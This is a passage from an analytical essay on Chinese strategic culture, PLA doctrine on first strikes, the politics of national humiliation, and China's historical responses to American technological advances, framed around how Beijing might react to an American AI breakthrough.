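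For the communist period, Johnston mapped four texts that Mao wrote between 1936 and 1957 and found the same ranking. In all four, victory depends on building up superior force and then attacking. Mao had read some of the ancient texts by 1913, but by the 1920s he had also encountered the ideas of Lenin and the Prussian war theorist Clausewitz. Johnston accepts that their influence is hard to separate from that of the classics.

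### A culture of calculation

Johnston also acknowledges a larger difficulty, which is that one standard version of realism makes almost the same predictions as parabellum, because it holds that any state becomes more coercive as its relative power grows. He keeps the cultural explanation because the same outlook lasted under emperors and communists, against very different enemies, and into the 1990s, when China was safer than it had been for decades and an outlook produced by danger alone should have faded.

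That is a reasonable argument about where the beliefs came from, but it doesn't help much with forecasting. Ford (2016), in *Realpolitik with Chinese Characteristics*, also rejects the official story and thinks the main feature of Chinese strategic culture is realism about opportunities and potential losses. If he and Johnston are right, a forecaster who knew the culture well would mostly make the same predictions as one who ignored it and weighed the likely gains and losses.

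Johnston's book cites studies finding that China used violence in 72% of its foreign policy crises, compared with 27% for the Soviet Union and 18% for the United States. As with his dispute data, part of this gap may come from what China was fighting over.

### The cult of defense

Scobell agrees that Chinese leaders see the world in realist terms, but he doesn't think the Confucian tradition is only for show. In his view, most of them sincerely believe China is peaceful and conclude that any war it fights must be just and defensive. He calls this the "Chinese cult of defense". It makes them more willing to fight, because they never have to think of themselves as aggressors. He suggests, partly in jest, that their rule is to use force sparingly but to repeat it as often as needed.

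Scobell adds that China's leaders take calculated risks because they think they can limit a war's scale, area and timing. They judge wars by their political results, as Deng did in 1979, and believe every war China has fought since 1949 has succeeded. This is worrying if true, because leaders who don't recognise their past failures have little reason to doubt their next plan.

Johnston thinks the peaceful language is mostly idealised talk, whereas Scobell thinks leaders believe it. Only private records could settle this, and the available ones are mixed. In 1962 Mao seems to have sincerely, but mistakenly, believed that India wanted Tibet. Deng's wish to test his army in Vietnam fits Scobell's view less well, because a leader who thought the war was purely defensive would hardly have needed that reason.

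Scobell also concedes that most countries' leaders see their own wars as defensive, though he thinks the belief is unusually strong in China. He admits that studies of strategic culture, including his own, often fail to show that culture caused the decisions they describe.

### Hit hard, then leave

Stevens, of Oxford University and the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, re-examined the Seven Military Classics in his July 2026 study of war by punishment. He points out that most of the *Art of War* is about fighting cleverly, though peaceful readings of Sunzi rely heavily on one line about subduing the enemy without fighting. Sunzi would rather spoil an enemy's plans or break up its alliances than meet it in battle, and he likes sieges least, but he wants to conserve resources rather than to be virtuous.

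Stevens also finds a preference in most of the classics for striking first, by surprise and with overwhelming force. Most of them warn against long wars too. He combines these two ideas in his theory of punitive war, a quick blow followed by withdrawal.

This theory is more specific than Johnston's, so it is easier to check. The withdrawals of 1962 and 1979 fit it, as does the ambush on Zhenbao in 1969. Korea does not, because China fought there for almost three years, and Stevens uses that war only to show how Beijing justifies itself. China also kept the islands and reefs it seized in 1974, 1988 and 1994. Stevens explains these seizures as opportunities China took when its opponents were weak or isolated. In 1994, for example, the American navy had recently left its base in the Philippines. That may well be right, but then whether China withdraws depends on whether it wants to teach a lesson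 or take land, and a forecaster would have to know which before using the theory.

Stevens also suggests that a Chinese first strike might come without the rising tension and troop build-up that usually precede a Western attack. Beijing's long public threats before the wars with India and Vietnam are evidence against this.

He accepts that nobody can now show that the classics influence decisions in Beijing, because Xi's government is too closed. There are signs that Xi is interested in them. A party website lists the *Thirty-Six Stratagems*, a text close to Sunzi's ideas, among the books on his shelf, and he has echoed Sunzi's opening line about the importance of war. But this is weak evidence of how Xi would behave in a crisis.

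### What would each theory have predicted?

The table compares the theories with a plain account of costs and benefits. Its forecasts are what someone who accepted each theory would most naturally have expected beforehand. Feng, Johnston and Scobell did not make these forecasts.

| Period | Confucian defence (Feng) | Parabellum (Johnston) | Cult of defense (Scobell) | Costs and benefits alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
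| 1950 | Fight only if warnings fail | Wait, because the United States is stronger | Fight and call it defence | Fight if American troops on the Yalu seem worse than war |
| 1962 | Keep bargaining with a weaker India | Attack while China is stronger | Attack and call it defence | Attack if India will otherwise take more land |
| 1979 | Do not invade | Attack Vietnam but avoid the Soviet Union | Attack and call it defence | Attack if the Soviet Union seems unlikely to respond |
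| Since 1990 | Use less force as China grows stronger | Use more force as China grows stronger | Use force readily in crises | Use little force while war would be very costly |

The Korean War fits Johnston's theory badly. China was much weaker than the United States, so under *quan bian* Mao should have waited. A defender could reply that China had plenty of soldiers near the battlefield and planned to attack the weaker South Koreans first. But if one can decide after a war whether the local or the overall balance mattered, the theory can be made to fit almost any war. The 1969 ambush of Soviet troops raises the same problem. The parabellum model fits the wars of 1962 and 1979 much better, since in both China attacked a weaker neighbour after working out what the great powers would do.

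The Confucian view is partly right about 1950, when Zhou sent a warning, but Mao was already offering troops in July, while North Korea was winning. The view fits the withdrawal from India better than the attack. It fits the invasion of Vietnam worst, because China attacked a smaller country that was not about to invade it.

The Confucian view fits the years since 1990 surprisingly well. China has become far stronger but has fought very little, whereas *quan bian* seems to imply that it would fight more as it grew stronger. Johnston's defenders can say that China has been waiting until it is strong enough to face the American navy near Taiwan. The Confucian view also fits China's border settlements with weaker neighbours, but it is harder to reconcile with Beijing's treatment of the Philippines, whose fishermen and weak maritime forces China has bullied since 2012, by Stevens's account. Scobell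 would have expected more violence in this period than there has been.

The cultural theories therefore add little to a forecast of whether China will fight. But the last column seems more reliable than it is, because every entry contains a condition that somebody has to judge. Johnson (2006) argues in *Strategic Culture* that rational behaviour itself depends on culture, since people weigh ideals as well as material gains. For instance, an outsider who considered only territory could not have predicted that in 1958 Mao would prefer to leave the coastal islands in Chiang's hands as a link between Taiwan and the mainland.

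### Two opposite mistakes

Chinese behaviour is easy to explain by culture after the event. If China attacks, a writer can cite parabellum. If it waits, the writer can cite *quan bian*, and if it attacks and then withdraws, Sunzi's warning against long wars. Scobell complains that weak work of this kind amounts to saying that the Chinese act as they do because that is how the Chinese act.

Someone who expects *quan bian* to govern Beijing's response to an American AI breakthrough should say in advance whether China counts as the strong side or the weak one. If it is weak, the rule implies patience and perhaps a deal. If it is strong enough to attack but about to lose that strength, the rule doesn't settle what it would do, and the forecaster has to return to Christensen's argument about closing windows.

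The opposite mistake is mirror imaging, or assuming that Beijing reasons as Washington does. For instance, an American who would believe a promise not to misuse a breakthrough might assume that Chinese leaders would believe it too. Johnston still thinks studying strategic culture is a useful check on this. But in *Caveat Emptor*, a set of lecture slides, Johnston (2023) also warns against "maximum difference imaging", in which each country imagines the other as its complete opposite. He thinks the United States and China are especially prone to it. Americans commonly picture the Chinese as masters of deception and long-term strategy, and he mentions Henry Kissinger's comparison of Chinese strategy with the board game Go. The Chinese stereotype is that Americans are bent on domination and the Chinese are naturally peaceful.

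Johnston's slides describe several strategic cultures inside China. One, which draws on Maoism, Leninism and ethnic stereotypes, holds that conflict is everywhere and that one side's gain is the other's loss. A second is ordinary realism, which allows for some shared interests. A third is liberal and holds that trade and international institutions can contain conflict. People from these groups could react very differently to the same American AI system. The first group would probably see it as a weapon, while the liberals might look for a way to share its benefits.

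The dominant culture can also change, or turn out to resemble the observer's own. Even a stable culture may fail to explain what a government does, because a leader's personality, domestic opposition, military routine or the enemy's behaviour can matter more. Johnston therefore advises against speaking of "Chinese strategic culture" and prefers to say that the people making decisions in Beijing at a given time hold a particular set of beliefs. This is more cautious than his work of the 1990s, which traced one dominant culture from the ancient texts to Mao and beyond.

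### What a forecaster can still use

The most dependable prediction is that Beijing will describe any first strike as self-defence. Stevens notes that it did so in 1962, 1969 and 1979. In 2022 it also called its live-fire drills around Taiwan "a legitimate act of self-defense", although they were a response to a visit by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. If China sabotaged or attacked an American AI programme, it would almost certainly say that the United States had started the conflict, perhaps by restricting chip exports or trying to dominate China with the new system.

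China's promise not to attack unless attacked is not very reassuring, because Beijing decides what counts as an attack. Chinese accusations of American aggression aren't a reliable sign of war either, since officials make them often and rarely follow them with force.

If Scobell is right that China's leaders believe what they say, they might also expect others to see a limited strike as defensive, and then be surprised by the size of the American response. Their confidence that they can keep a conflict small would make this misjudgment worse.

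Beijing's view of the United States could also affect its response. Scobell found that Chinese strategists saw American strategic culture as expansionist, quick to attack and obsessed with technology. Someone who believes this is more likely to treat an American AI breakthrough as preparation for an attack, and so to see a Chinese strike as preemptive. But Scobell was writing in 2002 and drew mainly on military strategists, who may take a darker view of foreign countries than other Chinese officials do.

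## What does Chinese military doctrine say about striking first?

The belief that China only fights in self-defence, which Scobell calls the cult of defense, is also part of its official military strategy, active defense. The strategy goes back to Mao, who in 1936 dismissed purely passive defence as a sham and wrote that real defence means defending in order to counter-attack. *China's Military Strategy* (2015), a defence white paper published in official English translation by Xinhua, describes active defense as the unity of "strategic defense and operational and tactical offense". China promises not to start a war, but once it is in one, its commanders may attack whenever that helps.

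The white paper also repeats the slogan "We will not attack unless we are attacked", which Mao used in 1939 about the Chinese Nationalists, then his uneasy allies against Japan. Xi keeps the slogan in his guidelines for the armed forces, which Stevens quotes, and tells the PLA to combine deterring war with winning it.

### Two maxims about timing

Two Chinese sayings about when to strike seem to conflict. *Houfa zhiren*, which Xinhua translates as "post-emptive strike", means gaining mastery by striking only after the enemy has struck. *Xianfa zhiren* means gaining the initiative by striking first. The white paper lists only *houfa zhiren* among China's principles, but PLA textbooks have recommended both.

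The textbooks reconcile the two principles by applying *houfa zhiren* (striking second) to the party leaders' decision to go to war and *xianfa zhiren* (striking first) to how commanders fight. A Chinese general could therefore plan a surprise offensive, like the one against India in October 1962, and still believe that China had struck second, because in his view India had started the conflict by taking Chinese land.

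This is reasonable in principle, since nobody expects an invaded country to let the enemy fire first in every later battle. But much depends on what Beijing counts as an enemy strike.

### What counts as the enemy's first shot

Two PLA institutions publish books called *The Science of Military Strategy*. The Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's main research institute, issued editions in 1987, 2001 and 2013. The National Defense University, which trains senior officers, last revised its version in 2020.

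Foreign readers worry most about a passage in the 2001 edition of *The science of military strategy*. In the English translation published in Beijing, Peng and Yao (2005) warn that striking second does not mean waiting passively to be hit. They distinguish a political "first shot" from a tactical one, and argue that if another country or organisation violates a state's sovereignty or territorial integrity, that state has the right to fire first on the battlefield. They include separatists among the possible violators, so a declaration of independence by Taiwan could count as the enemy's first shot even without any Taiwanese military action.

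China put a similar idea into law in March 2005. The Anti-Secession Law allows "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes, if a major incident occurs that would lead to secession, or if the possibilities for peaceful unification are "completely exhausted". The last condition can be met without anyone having acted. The English version of the textbook appeared the same year, and the PLA may have meant it partly as a warning to Washington and Taipei.

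The 2013 edition keeps active defense but adds "forward defense", which means fighting further from China's borders and coast to gain depth. According to Jamestown Foundation's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*, the 2020 book adds material on the military's strategic guidelines, major wars and "intelligentized" warfare, the PLA's term for war fought with AI. Both later books keep the rule about striking second.

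Western analysts still usually quote the 2001 edition to show that a political act can trigger a Chinese attack. One reason may be that it was the only edition in English for years. The 2013 edition first circulated abroad in Chinese after an American group obtained a copy and posted it online, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *China's Science of Military Strategy (2013)*. A US Air Force research centre later translated the 2013 and 2020 editions. The 2005 law is still in force, so it makes little practical difference over Taiwan whether the 2013 and 2020 editors rejected the political trigger or took it for granted.

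### Opening moves in space and cyberspace

The 2001 edition is much blunter about information operations, which include hacking and jamming. It urges commanders to "gain the initiative through striking first" and to practise "active offense". Jamestown Foundation's *The Latest Indication of the PLA's Network Warfare Strategy* compares it with the 2013 edition and a 2015 text from the National Defense University, and finds that both later texts put relatively more weight on defence. The emphasis may have shifted because China by then had far more networks of its own to protect. But the 2015 text still says that victory in war starts with victory in cyberspace.

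American forces depend on satellites and data links to find targets and talk to each other. Kirchberger, a German specialist on China's military, points out in a piece for the Heritage Foundation that this dependence makes them stronger but also leaves them vulnerable. A Chinese commander who expected war would have good reason to jam radios, blind satellites and disable networks in the first hours of the war, before the other side could use them.

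It is especially hard to tell who struck first in cyberspace. PLA writers argue that China must identify critical infrastructure targets in peacetime. To do that, its hackers may have to break into a network years before any war, and the victim can't easily tell whether they came to spy or to prepare an attack. Sabotaging the computers that train an American AI model would raise the same problem.

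### Nuclear weapons

China has a stricter rule for nuclear weapons. After its first nuclear test, in October 1964, it promised never to use them first at any time or under any circumstances, which is still its official policy. The promise applies however a war begins, so the distinction between politics and the battlefield does not create an exception.

Some Chinese writers want China to abandon its policy of not using nuclear weapons first because they worry about prompt global strike, an American plan to hit distant targets very quickly with non-nuclear weapons. If such weapons could destroy China's nuclear missiles on the ground, China might lose its ability to retaliate even though the United States had not used a nuclear weapon. Kirchberger describes many technical Chinese articles that recommend giving up no-first-use in response, but Beijing has not done so.

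The more active debate concerns launch on warning, which means firing after sensors detect incoming enemy missiles but before they land. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* says that China could do this once it had the necessary equipment, and that it would be consistent with no-first-use because the enemy would already have launched. The US Defense Department has reported since 2020 that China is moving toward this posture.

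China's new missile silos fit that claim but do not prove it. Analysts using satellite images found about 250 under construction in Gansu and Xinjiang, and in August 2021 American intelligence identified another large field in Inner Mongolia. Silos are easy to locate, so one good way to protect the missiles inside is to launch them before an attack arrives. But Kirchberger notes that Beijing could also leave many silos empty so that an enemy would waste warheads on them.

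Launch on warning could also lead Chinese leaders to break their promise by accident. If their sensors gave a false alarm, or they mistook a conventional missile for a nuclear one, they could use nuclear weapons first while believing they were retaliating.

### How much authority each source has

The military strategic guidelines have the most authority, because the Central Military Commission issues them and the whole PLA has to follow them. Beijing does not publish them in full, so outsiders rely on white papers and leaders' speeches. The guidelines can change for reasons that have little to do with immediate danger. Fravel notes that China made its most radical change to them in 1993, when its leaders thought the region was less threatening than at any time since 1949.

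Academy and university textbooks come next. Taiwan in Perspective's *People's Liberation Army textbooks* (2015) quotes American analysts who consider the academy's three editions authoritative on PLA strategy. The 2020 book has a similar standing at the National Defense University. The introduction to an English translation of its deterrence chapter, PLA National Defense University's *Science of Military Strategy (2020 Ed.) Chapter 8* (2020), calls the book an authoritative reference for senior officers. These textbooks show what officers are supposed to learn, but the Politburo can decide whether to go to war without following them.

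Essays in military newspapers are weaker evidence. Editors check them against the party line but also run pieces that explore ideas nobody has adopted. Speeches and books by individual officers, especially retired ones, are weaker still. Jamestown Foundation's *China's Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare* warns that many PLA officers who theorise grandly about information warfare speak only for themselves.

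In December 2018 Luo Yuan, a retired major general, told an awards ceremony for the Chinese arms industry that the United States was most afraid of casualties. He said that sinking one American aircraft carrier would cause 5,000 casualties and sinking two would cause 10,000. The speech made headlines as a call for a preemptive attack, but in the passages that Kirchberger quotes, Luo does not say that China should strike before a war has begun. He also admits that he is "not an expert" on American weaknesses. Kirchberger accepts that his idea may not be mainstream among China's leaders, but she thinks it would be dangerous to assume that only a few rogue thinkers share it.

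That is reasonable as a warning, but a forecaster can learn very little about policy from the speech. Luo had retired and commanded no forces. Kirchberger describes him as holding a post at the Academy of Military Sciences, which writes the textbooks, so readers could easily mistake him for its spokesman. In 2005 another general, Zhu Chenghu, told foreign reporters that China might answer American conventional strikes with nuclear weapons. The foreign ministry said this was his personal view, and no-first-use is still China's policy two decades later.

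### Would China hit American forces first over Taiwan?

Some alarming predictions come from serious analysts rather than careless quotation. Larry Wortzel, an American expert on the PLA, argues, according to Breaking Defense, that China is more likely to launch a massive preemptive strike in a crisis because it believes it is much weaker than the United States. If China let American ships and aircraft gather near Taiwan, it might lose the chance to stop them. Johnston's *quan bian* implies the opposite, that the weaker side should wait.

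Wuthnow (2025), in *How China Could Counter U.S. Intervention in War Over Taiwan*, notes that some American wargames assume the PLA would strike first. He describes other ways China could try to keep the United States out. It could invade Taiwan by surprise before American forces mobilised, press American allies to refuse access to their bases, or rely on strategic deterrence, which in PLA usage includes nuclear threats.

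A surprise invasion would still be a first strike, but against Taiwan. The choice between Wortzel's prediction and Wuthnow's alternatives probably depends on how certain Chinese leaders are that the United States will fight. If they are sure, hitting American bases early could save many Chinese ships, but if they are not, it would bring the United States into a war it might have avoided. The textbooks' instruction to seize the initiative doesn't settle the choice, because the Politburo would still have to predict what an American president will do.

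### The PLA Daily essay on AGI

*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), an essay in the PLA's official newspaper, comes closest to linking the logic of striking first to an AI breakthrough. Rong and Hu argue that AGI would be far more disruptive than today's military AI. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", but they spell it out once and then use the English acronym, which suggests that they mean machines as capable as humans.

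They expect AGI to give attackers an advantage through fast swarms of autonomous weapons. Striking first would then be the best defensive strategy, which would upset the balance between attack and defence and make war more likely. They accept that AGI could reduce miscalculation by improving intelligence, but fear it could also make leaders overconfident and tempt them into desperate gambles. A much weaker side might get no chance to act at all. They also think it will be easy to overestimate what an adversary's system can do, because no one has practical experience with AGI. They call for China to guard against an adversary's surprise strike with AGI.

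In context, the line about striking first is a warning about a dangerous incentive, not a statement of Chinese policy. It follows a summary of what "some scholars" think, so it may not be entirely the authors' own view. They also insist that humans must stay in control of AI. Still, the essay is good evidence that some people who teach senior Chinese officers have thought about how AGI could make both sides afraid to wait.

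Rong and Hu both work at the National Defense University's College of Joint Operations. Hu has held the rank of major general and was chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system, so his views are more relevant than Luo's. But the essay appeared on page 7, in a forum section, as part of a long-running column. Its translator, who used AI assistance, found no follow-up. PLA writing on AI in 2025 and 2026 moved on to practical matters such as procurement and using models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

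### Could a technical lead count as a first shot?

No known Chinese doctrinal text treats a rival's technical advance alone as a first shot. Peng and Yao say a first shot must violate sovereignty or territory. Rong and Hu fear an attack carried out with AGI, which is different from an American company announcing that it has built AGI.

Chinese writing on prompt global strike is a useful comparison because that American technology also seemed to threaten China's ability to retaliate. Lora Saalman, a specialist on Chinese nuclear thinking whom Kirchberger quotes, found that Chinese analysts saw it as the sword and missile defence as the shield in an American search for "absolute security", which would let Washington attack preemptively. Kirchberger adds that Chinese military commentators tend to treat any American programme as real, even if it is unfunded or already cancelled. But the articles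 she describes recommend countermeasures such as tougher satellites and better offensive cyber weapons. Even the proposal to drop no-first-use was about what China should do in a war, and the writers did not suggest attacking the United States to stop the programme.

The absence of a text is only moderate evidence, because officers writing in 2001 or 2013 had little reason to consider AGI and actual war plans are secret. Beijing can also define self-defence very broadly, as it did in 1979. If an American system broke into Chinese military networks, Chinese leaders could call that a violation of sovereignty without changing their doctrine. If they concluded that an American lead in AI had ended any hope of peaceful unification with Taiwan, the last condition of the 2005 law would already allow them to use force.

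## Does the memory of national humiliation make Beijing readier to gamble over technology?

Under Chinese doctrine, the party's leaders decide whether to go to war. Many writers think these leaders are unusually afraid of falling behind because of what happened to China before 1949. Britain defeated the Qing dynasty in the first Opium War, from 1839 to 1842. Over the next hundred years Western powers, Russia and Japan invaded China, seized territory and imposed treaties on it. The party calls this the century of humiliation and takes credit for ending it.

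The official lesson of the national humiliation is the slogan *luohou jiuyao aida*, or "the backward will be beaten". Yi Wang (2020), in *'The Backward Will Be Beaten'*, describes it as the main thing Chinese people are supposed to remember about the humiliation. The slogan blames China's defeats on economic, military and technological backwardness, and it encourages people to see the world as a competition. Some Chinese intellectuals and internet users reject it, but the artist Cai Guoqiang remembers it more warmly. In the interview *People Who Fall Behind Will Be Beaten* (2010), he recalls that the government used it to tell people how far China lagged in technology, and that this "woke up" many who had been proud simply to have no foreign troops in the country.

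### From victors to victims

The party did not always emphasise humiliation. Under Mao, historians blamed China's decline mainly on its own corrupt rulers and celebrated the Communist victory over them. In *National Humiliation, History Education, and the Politics of Historical Memory*, Zheng Wang (2008) cites a search of the National Library of China's records that found no new books about "national humiliation" published between 1947 and 1990. He traces the new emphasis on humiliation to the Tiananmen protests of 1989. Five days after the army crushed them, Deng Xiaoping told its commanders that the party's biggest mistake in ten years had been in education, because it had not told people enough about what the old China was like.

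In March 1991 Jiang Zemin, the party's general secretary, wrote to the education minister that schools should teach modern Chinese history to everyone, even kindergarteners. New textbooks followed in 1992, and the subject became part of the university entrance examination for science students too. General Tso, a Qing commander, had been a villain in the old textbooks because he suppressed a peasant rebellion, but in the new ones he was a hero who had defeated Russian invasions in Xinjiang.

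The patriotic education campaign reached full scale in 1994. The next year the government chose 100 national sites for it, and 40 of them commemorate conflicts with foreigners, including 20 about the war with Japan, seven about the Opium Wars, four about Korea and one about the 1962 war with India. Zheng Wang thinks the campaign helped the party recover its legitimacy, partly because people had already heard similar stories from their parents and grandparents. But he does not claim to measure how much it increased nationalism.

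### Xi on falling behind

Xi has applied the same history to technology. In June 2014 he told China's academies of science and engineering that the Kangxi emperor had studied Western science with Jesuit missionaries around 1700, but that this knowledge had done nothing for the country's development. In May 2018, weeks after Washington cut off American parts to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, he told the same academies that China could not get key technologies by asking, buying or begging for them. Chinese officials call key technologies that a foreign government can withhold "chokepoints".

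The foreign press paid more attention to Xi's speech for the party's centenary in 2021, in which he warned that anyone who tried to bully China would have their heads bashed bloody. The Heritage Foundation's *Xi Jinping and the Shaking China* counts only about 770 of the speech's roughly 7,200 characters as being about the military and not being bullied. The speech was mostly about China's efforts to modernise and escape backwardness.

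In April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi told his colleagues to face China's shortcomings, master advanced chips and basic software, and "win superiority" in AI, according to the official summary translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He also wanted an early-warning system for AI risks. In January 2026 he compared AI to the industrial revolution but warned provincial governments against reckless spending, which had already left some data centres idle, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026).

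Xi's speech to the academies on July 8, 2026 was similar. He said China had to "seize the historic opportunity" and become a leading country in science and technology by 2035, as ECNS's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026) reports. He complained that China was still weak in original innovation and used its research money inefficiently.

In all these speeches Xi treats technological weakness as dangerous, and his remedy is more research, better chips and more trained people. He does not suggest stopping anyone else's progress. But he would be unlikely to announce a sabotage campaign to an audience of scientists, and when he spoke he thought China could catch up. *Decoding the Book of Xi Jinping* (Global Times, 2026) quotes a passage from his collected works in which he is "fully confident" that China can seize the opportunities of the new technological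 revolution. An American breakthrough might destroy that confidence, and his speeches are much weaker evidence of what he would do then.

### Two opposite predictions

The memory of humiliation could make Beijing readier to gamble. If backward countries get beaten, an American lead that China could never close would put it in permanent danger, and almost any risk might seem worth taking to prevent that lead. The political scientist Peter Gries, whom Zheng Wang cites, argues that shame about past traumas can lead people to exaggerate threats and want revenge. Wang lists three things that often bring the memory into a crisis: a sudden event, Chinese suffering, and an opponent with a history of wronging China. An American AI breakthrough could easily be sudden, and the United States has such a history. But Chinese people would not suffer directly unless Washington used the new system against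 them.

The other prediction is that Beijing would build, copy and wait. On this reading, the Qing lost because they were backward, so China must catch up, and fighting a stronger country too early would repeat the disaster. The party has used the slogan this way to justify its nuclear weapons and manned space flights, which took many years of patient work.

However, the party does not clearly teach that a weak country should avoid war. In 1900 the Boxers, a violent anti-foreign movement, provoked an invasion by eight foreign powers. The historian Yuan Weishi complained in 2006 that Chinese textbooks called the uprising a "magnificent feat of patriotism" and left out the Boxers' violence. The government closed the newspaper supplement that published his essay. The party also celebrates the Korean War, which China entered when it was far weaker than the United States. A Chinese student could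 reasonably conclude both that weakness is disastrous and that fighting a stronger enemy is heroic.

Which prediction is right probably depends on whether China's leaders think they can still catch up. If they do, the official history supports developing the technology themselves rather than using force. If they don't, it gives them a reason to act, but no reason to believe that attacking the United States would work.

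### Giving up land while teaching about its loss

Territorial disputes are a good test of whether the memory of humiliation controls Chinese policy, because lost land is central to that memory. Beijing offered concessions in 17 of its 23 disputes, which it should have found very hard to do if the memory controlled its policy. In May 1991, two months after Jiang's letter about teaching history, China signed a border agreement with the Soviet Union that left Moscow the land north of the Amur River. The Qing had surrendered that land under Russian pressure in 1858, and one of the 100 patriotic sites commemorates the Russian invasion of that year.

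Fravel attributes such territorial compromises to the party's insecurity at home. After Tiananmen, that insecurity also led the party to launch the patriotic education campaign, which taught children to resent the loss of Chinese land during the same period that Chinese diplomats were permanently giving up claims to some of it.

A defender of the first prediction could answer that most of these deals were with small neighbours that had played no part in the humiliation. According to a summary by the Rising Powers Initiative, an American research programme, a later book by Zheng Wang finds China more assertive toward the United States and Japan than toward smaller countries. The objection is fair for the deals with Burma or Nepal, but weaker for the Soviet Union, since Russia had taken more land from the Qing than anyone else. China has also not fought American forces since the patriotic education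 campaign began, despite its assertiveness toward the United States.

### How hawkish are ordinary Chinese people?

Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist, examined five surveys from 1998 to 2016. She found that most respondents wanted China to spend more on its armed forces and rely on them more, and supported sending troops to recover disputed islands. Young people, internet users and elites were more hawkish. But Kelley (2019), in *How hawkish is the Chinese public?*, quotes her as saying that support would drop by 20% if the question made clear that sending troops meant fighting.

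Johnston's surveys of Beijing residents seem to contradict hers. Between 2002 and 2015 the share who strongly agreed that people should support their government "even when it is wrong" fell sharply, and younger people were less nationalistic than older ones by every measure, according to ChinaFile's *Surprise Findings*. There was a large jump in 2009, the year after the Beijing Olympics, but it did not last. Beijing is not typical of China, though a national survey in 2008 gave very similar results.

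The two sets of findings are compatible because they measure different things. Johnston asked how people felt about their country and government, while Weiss looked at how they thought China should use its military. A young person can be less devoted to the government than her parents and still want it to take back an island. Johnston's data are nonetheless hard to reconcile with the idea that patriotic education makes each generation more nationalistic than the last, since only the young people in his surveys had been through the campaign.

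Today's public also seems confident rather than afraid. In a 2025 telephone poll of 1,002 adults, 97% said China was in a strong position in the world, and 76% thought technology and innovation were very important to its influence. Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues warn in *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership* that respondents may censor themselves. People who believe China is already strong may not worry much about backwardness, but they could be badly shocked if an American company proved them wrong.

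The most relevant survey covers American restrictions on selling chips to China. Zeller, Sexton and Liu (2026), in *Chinese Public Expect to be Treated as Equals in Trade*, asked 2,506 adults how Beijing should respond:

| Preferred response to American chip controls | Share |
|---|---|
| Restrict exports of rare earths (metals used in electronics and weapons) | 40% |
| Invest more in China's own chip industry | 35% |
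| Get around the controls through third countries | 21% |
| Negotiate with the United States | 4% |

The respondents were slightly more interested in hurting the United States than in building. In a separate question, 62% wanted Beijing to retaliate in a trade war even if this harmed China's economy. This gives the first prediction some support, but only for economic coercion. The four answers add up to 100% and none is military, so the survey cannot show whether anyone would risk a war over chips. CSIS's *Public Opinion in China* reports research by Pan and Xu, which found that many Chinese people are very patriotic but very few support war for patriotic goals.

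### Anger that the government can turn up or down

Public anger over foreign insults is often real. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Dingxin Zhao surveyed 1,211 students in Beijing. Zhao's paper, *An Angle on Nationalism in China Today*, found that their anger was genuine but looked more like momentary outrage than a lasting change in attitudes.

The government can also decide how far the anger goes. In April 2005 people in more than ten Chinese cities marched against Japan because its education ministry had approved a textbook that critics said whitewashed Japanese war crimes. Later that month the police declared unauthorised marches illegal, and the protests stopped. Green-Riley (2024) cites research arguing that Beijing permits or suppresses nationalist protests to strengthen its hand in negotiations. If foreign negotiators believe the public won't accept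 a compromise, they may offer more. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* notes that Beijing often says popular nationalism limits its room to compromise, even though it has extensive means of controlling public opinion.

Chinese officials have an incentive to exaggerate the public pressure on them, but some of it is real. Zheng Wang points out that people in China often see their government's foreign policy as soft when foreigners think it harsh. Weiss says the leaders are extremely afraid of any criticism that could grow into a movement against the party. She thinks this makes them more careful, because a government that promises a hawkish public a victory has to deliver one. The leaders can also win approval with tough talk alone, and Weiss finds no record of China starting wars to distract its people.

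### The generation in charge

Children who started primary school when the patriotic education campaign began in 1991 are now only about forty-one. Xi was born in 1953 and went to school under Mao, when textbooks blamed China's decline on its own rulers and presented the country as a victor. He has certainly absorbed the newer version and helped to spread it. But anyone who argues that patriotic education will push the Politburo into a gamble has to explain why it would so strongly affect people who were already adults when it started.

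China's leaders may hold strong nationalist views of their own, though nobody can survey the Politburo to find out. Johnston suggests that elite opinion or top leaders' personal preferences may explain China's coercion at sea better than popular nationalism does, according to an abstract published by the Rising Powers Initiative.

Public opinion would also affect some responses to an American AI breakthrough much more than others. Beijing could steal a model or sabotage a training run without telling its citizens, so their anger would neither force it to act nor stop it. Restricting rare earth exports would be popular. A public agreement would be harder to justify to citizens if it looked unequal. For example, if Washington demanded that China limit its AI and admit foreign inspectors while American companies kept their lead, many Chinese people would probably think of the treaties that foreign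 powers imposed on the Qing.

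## What did China do when the United States pulled ahead in military technology?

Beijing could use its official history of China's humiliation to justify either gambling to stop a stronger rival or patiently catching up with it. It has faced this choice at least eight times because of advances in American technology. It has mostly tried to catch up, and it has increasingly used economic pressure, but it has never attacked the United States to stop a technology.

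### Building the bomb

In November 1950, as Chinese troops drove UN forces south in Korea, President Truman told reporters that the United States was actively considering using the atomic bomb. In March 1955, during the first crisis over Taiwan's offshore islands, President Eisenhower said he saw no reason why nuclear weapons shouldn't be used against military targets just as one would use a bullet.

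*China Builds the Bomb* (1988), a history by John Lewis and Xue Litai, dates Mao's decision to build an atomic bomb to a meeting of party leaders on January 15, 1955. Mao called the bomb a paper tiger in public, but in April 1956 he told colleagues that China needed one if it did not want to be bullied. The Soviet Union promised help in 1957, but it refused to hand over a sample bomb in 1959 and withdrew its experts in 1960. China kept working on the bomb through the famine and tested its first one on October 16, 1964.

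For almost ten years, China faced a danger it could not remove and worked on its own deterrent. It did shell Jinmen in 1958, after the United States had put nuclear-capable missiles on Taiwan, but that crisis had several causes.

### When others considered striking China

In the early 1960s the United States was the one watching a rival, China, get close to a nuclear weapon. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, who studied the declassified American files, describe how officials considered air strikes and sabotage. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out Khrushchev about stopping the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. That September Kennedy asked Chiang Kai-shek's son whether aircraft could drop 300 to 500 commandos on a distant nuclear plant such as the one at Baotou.

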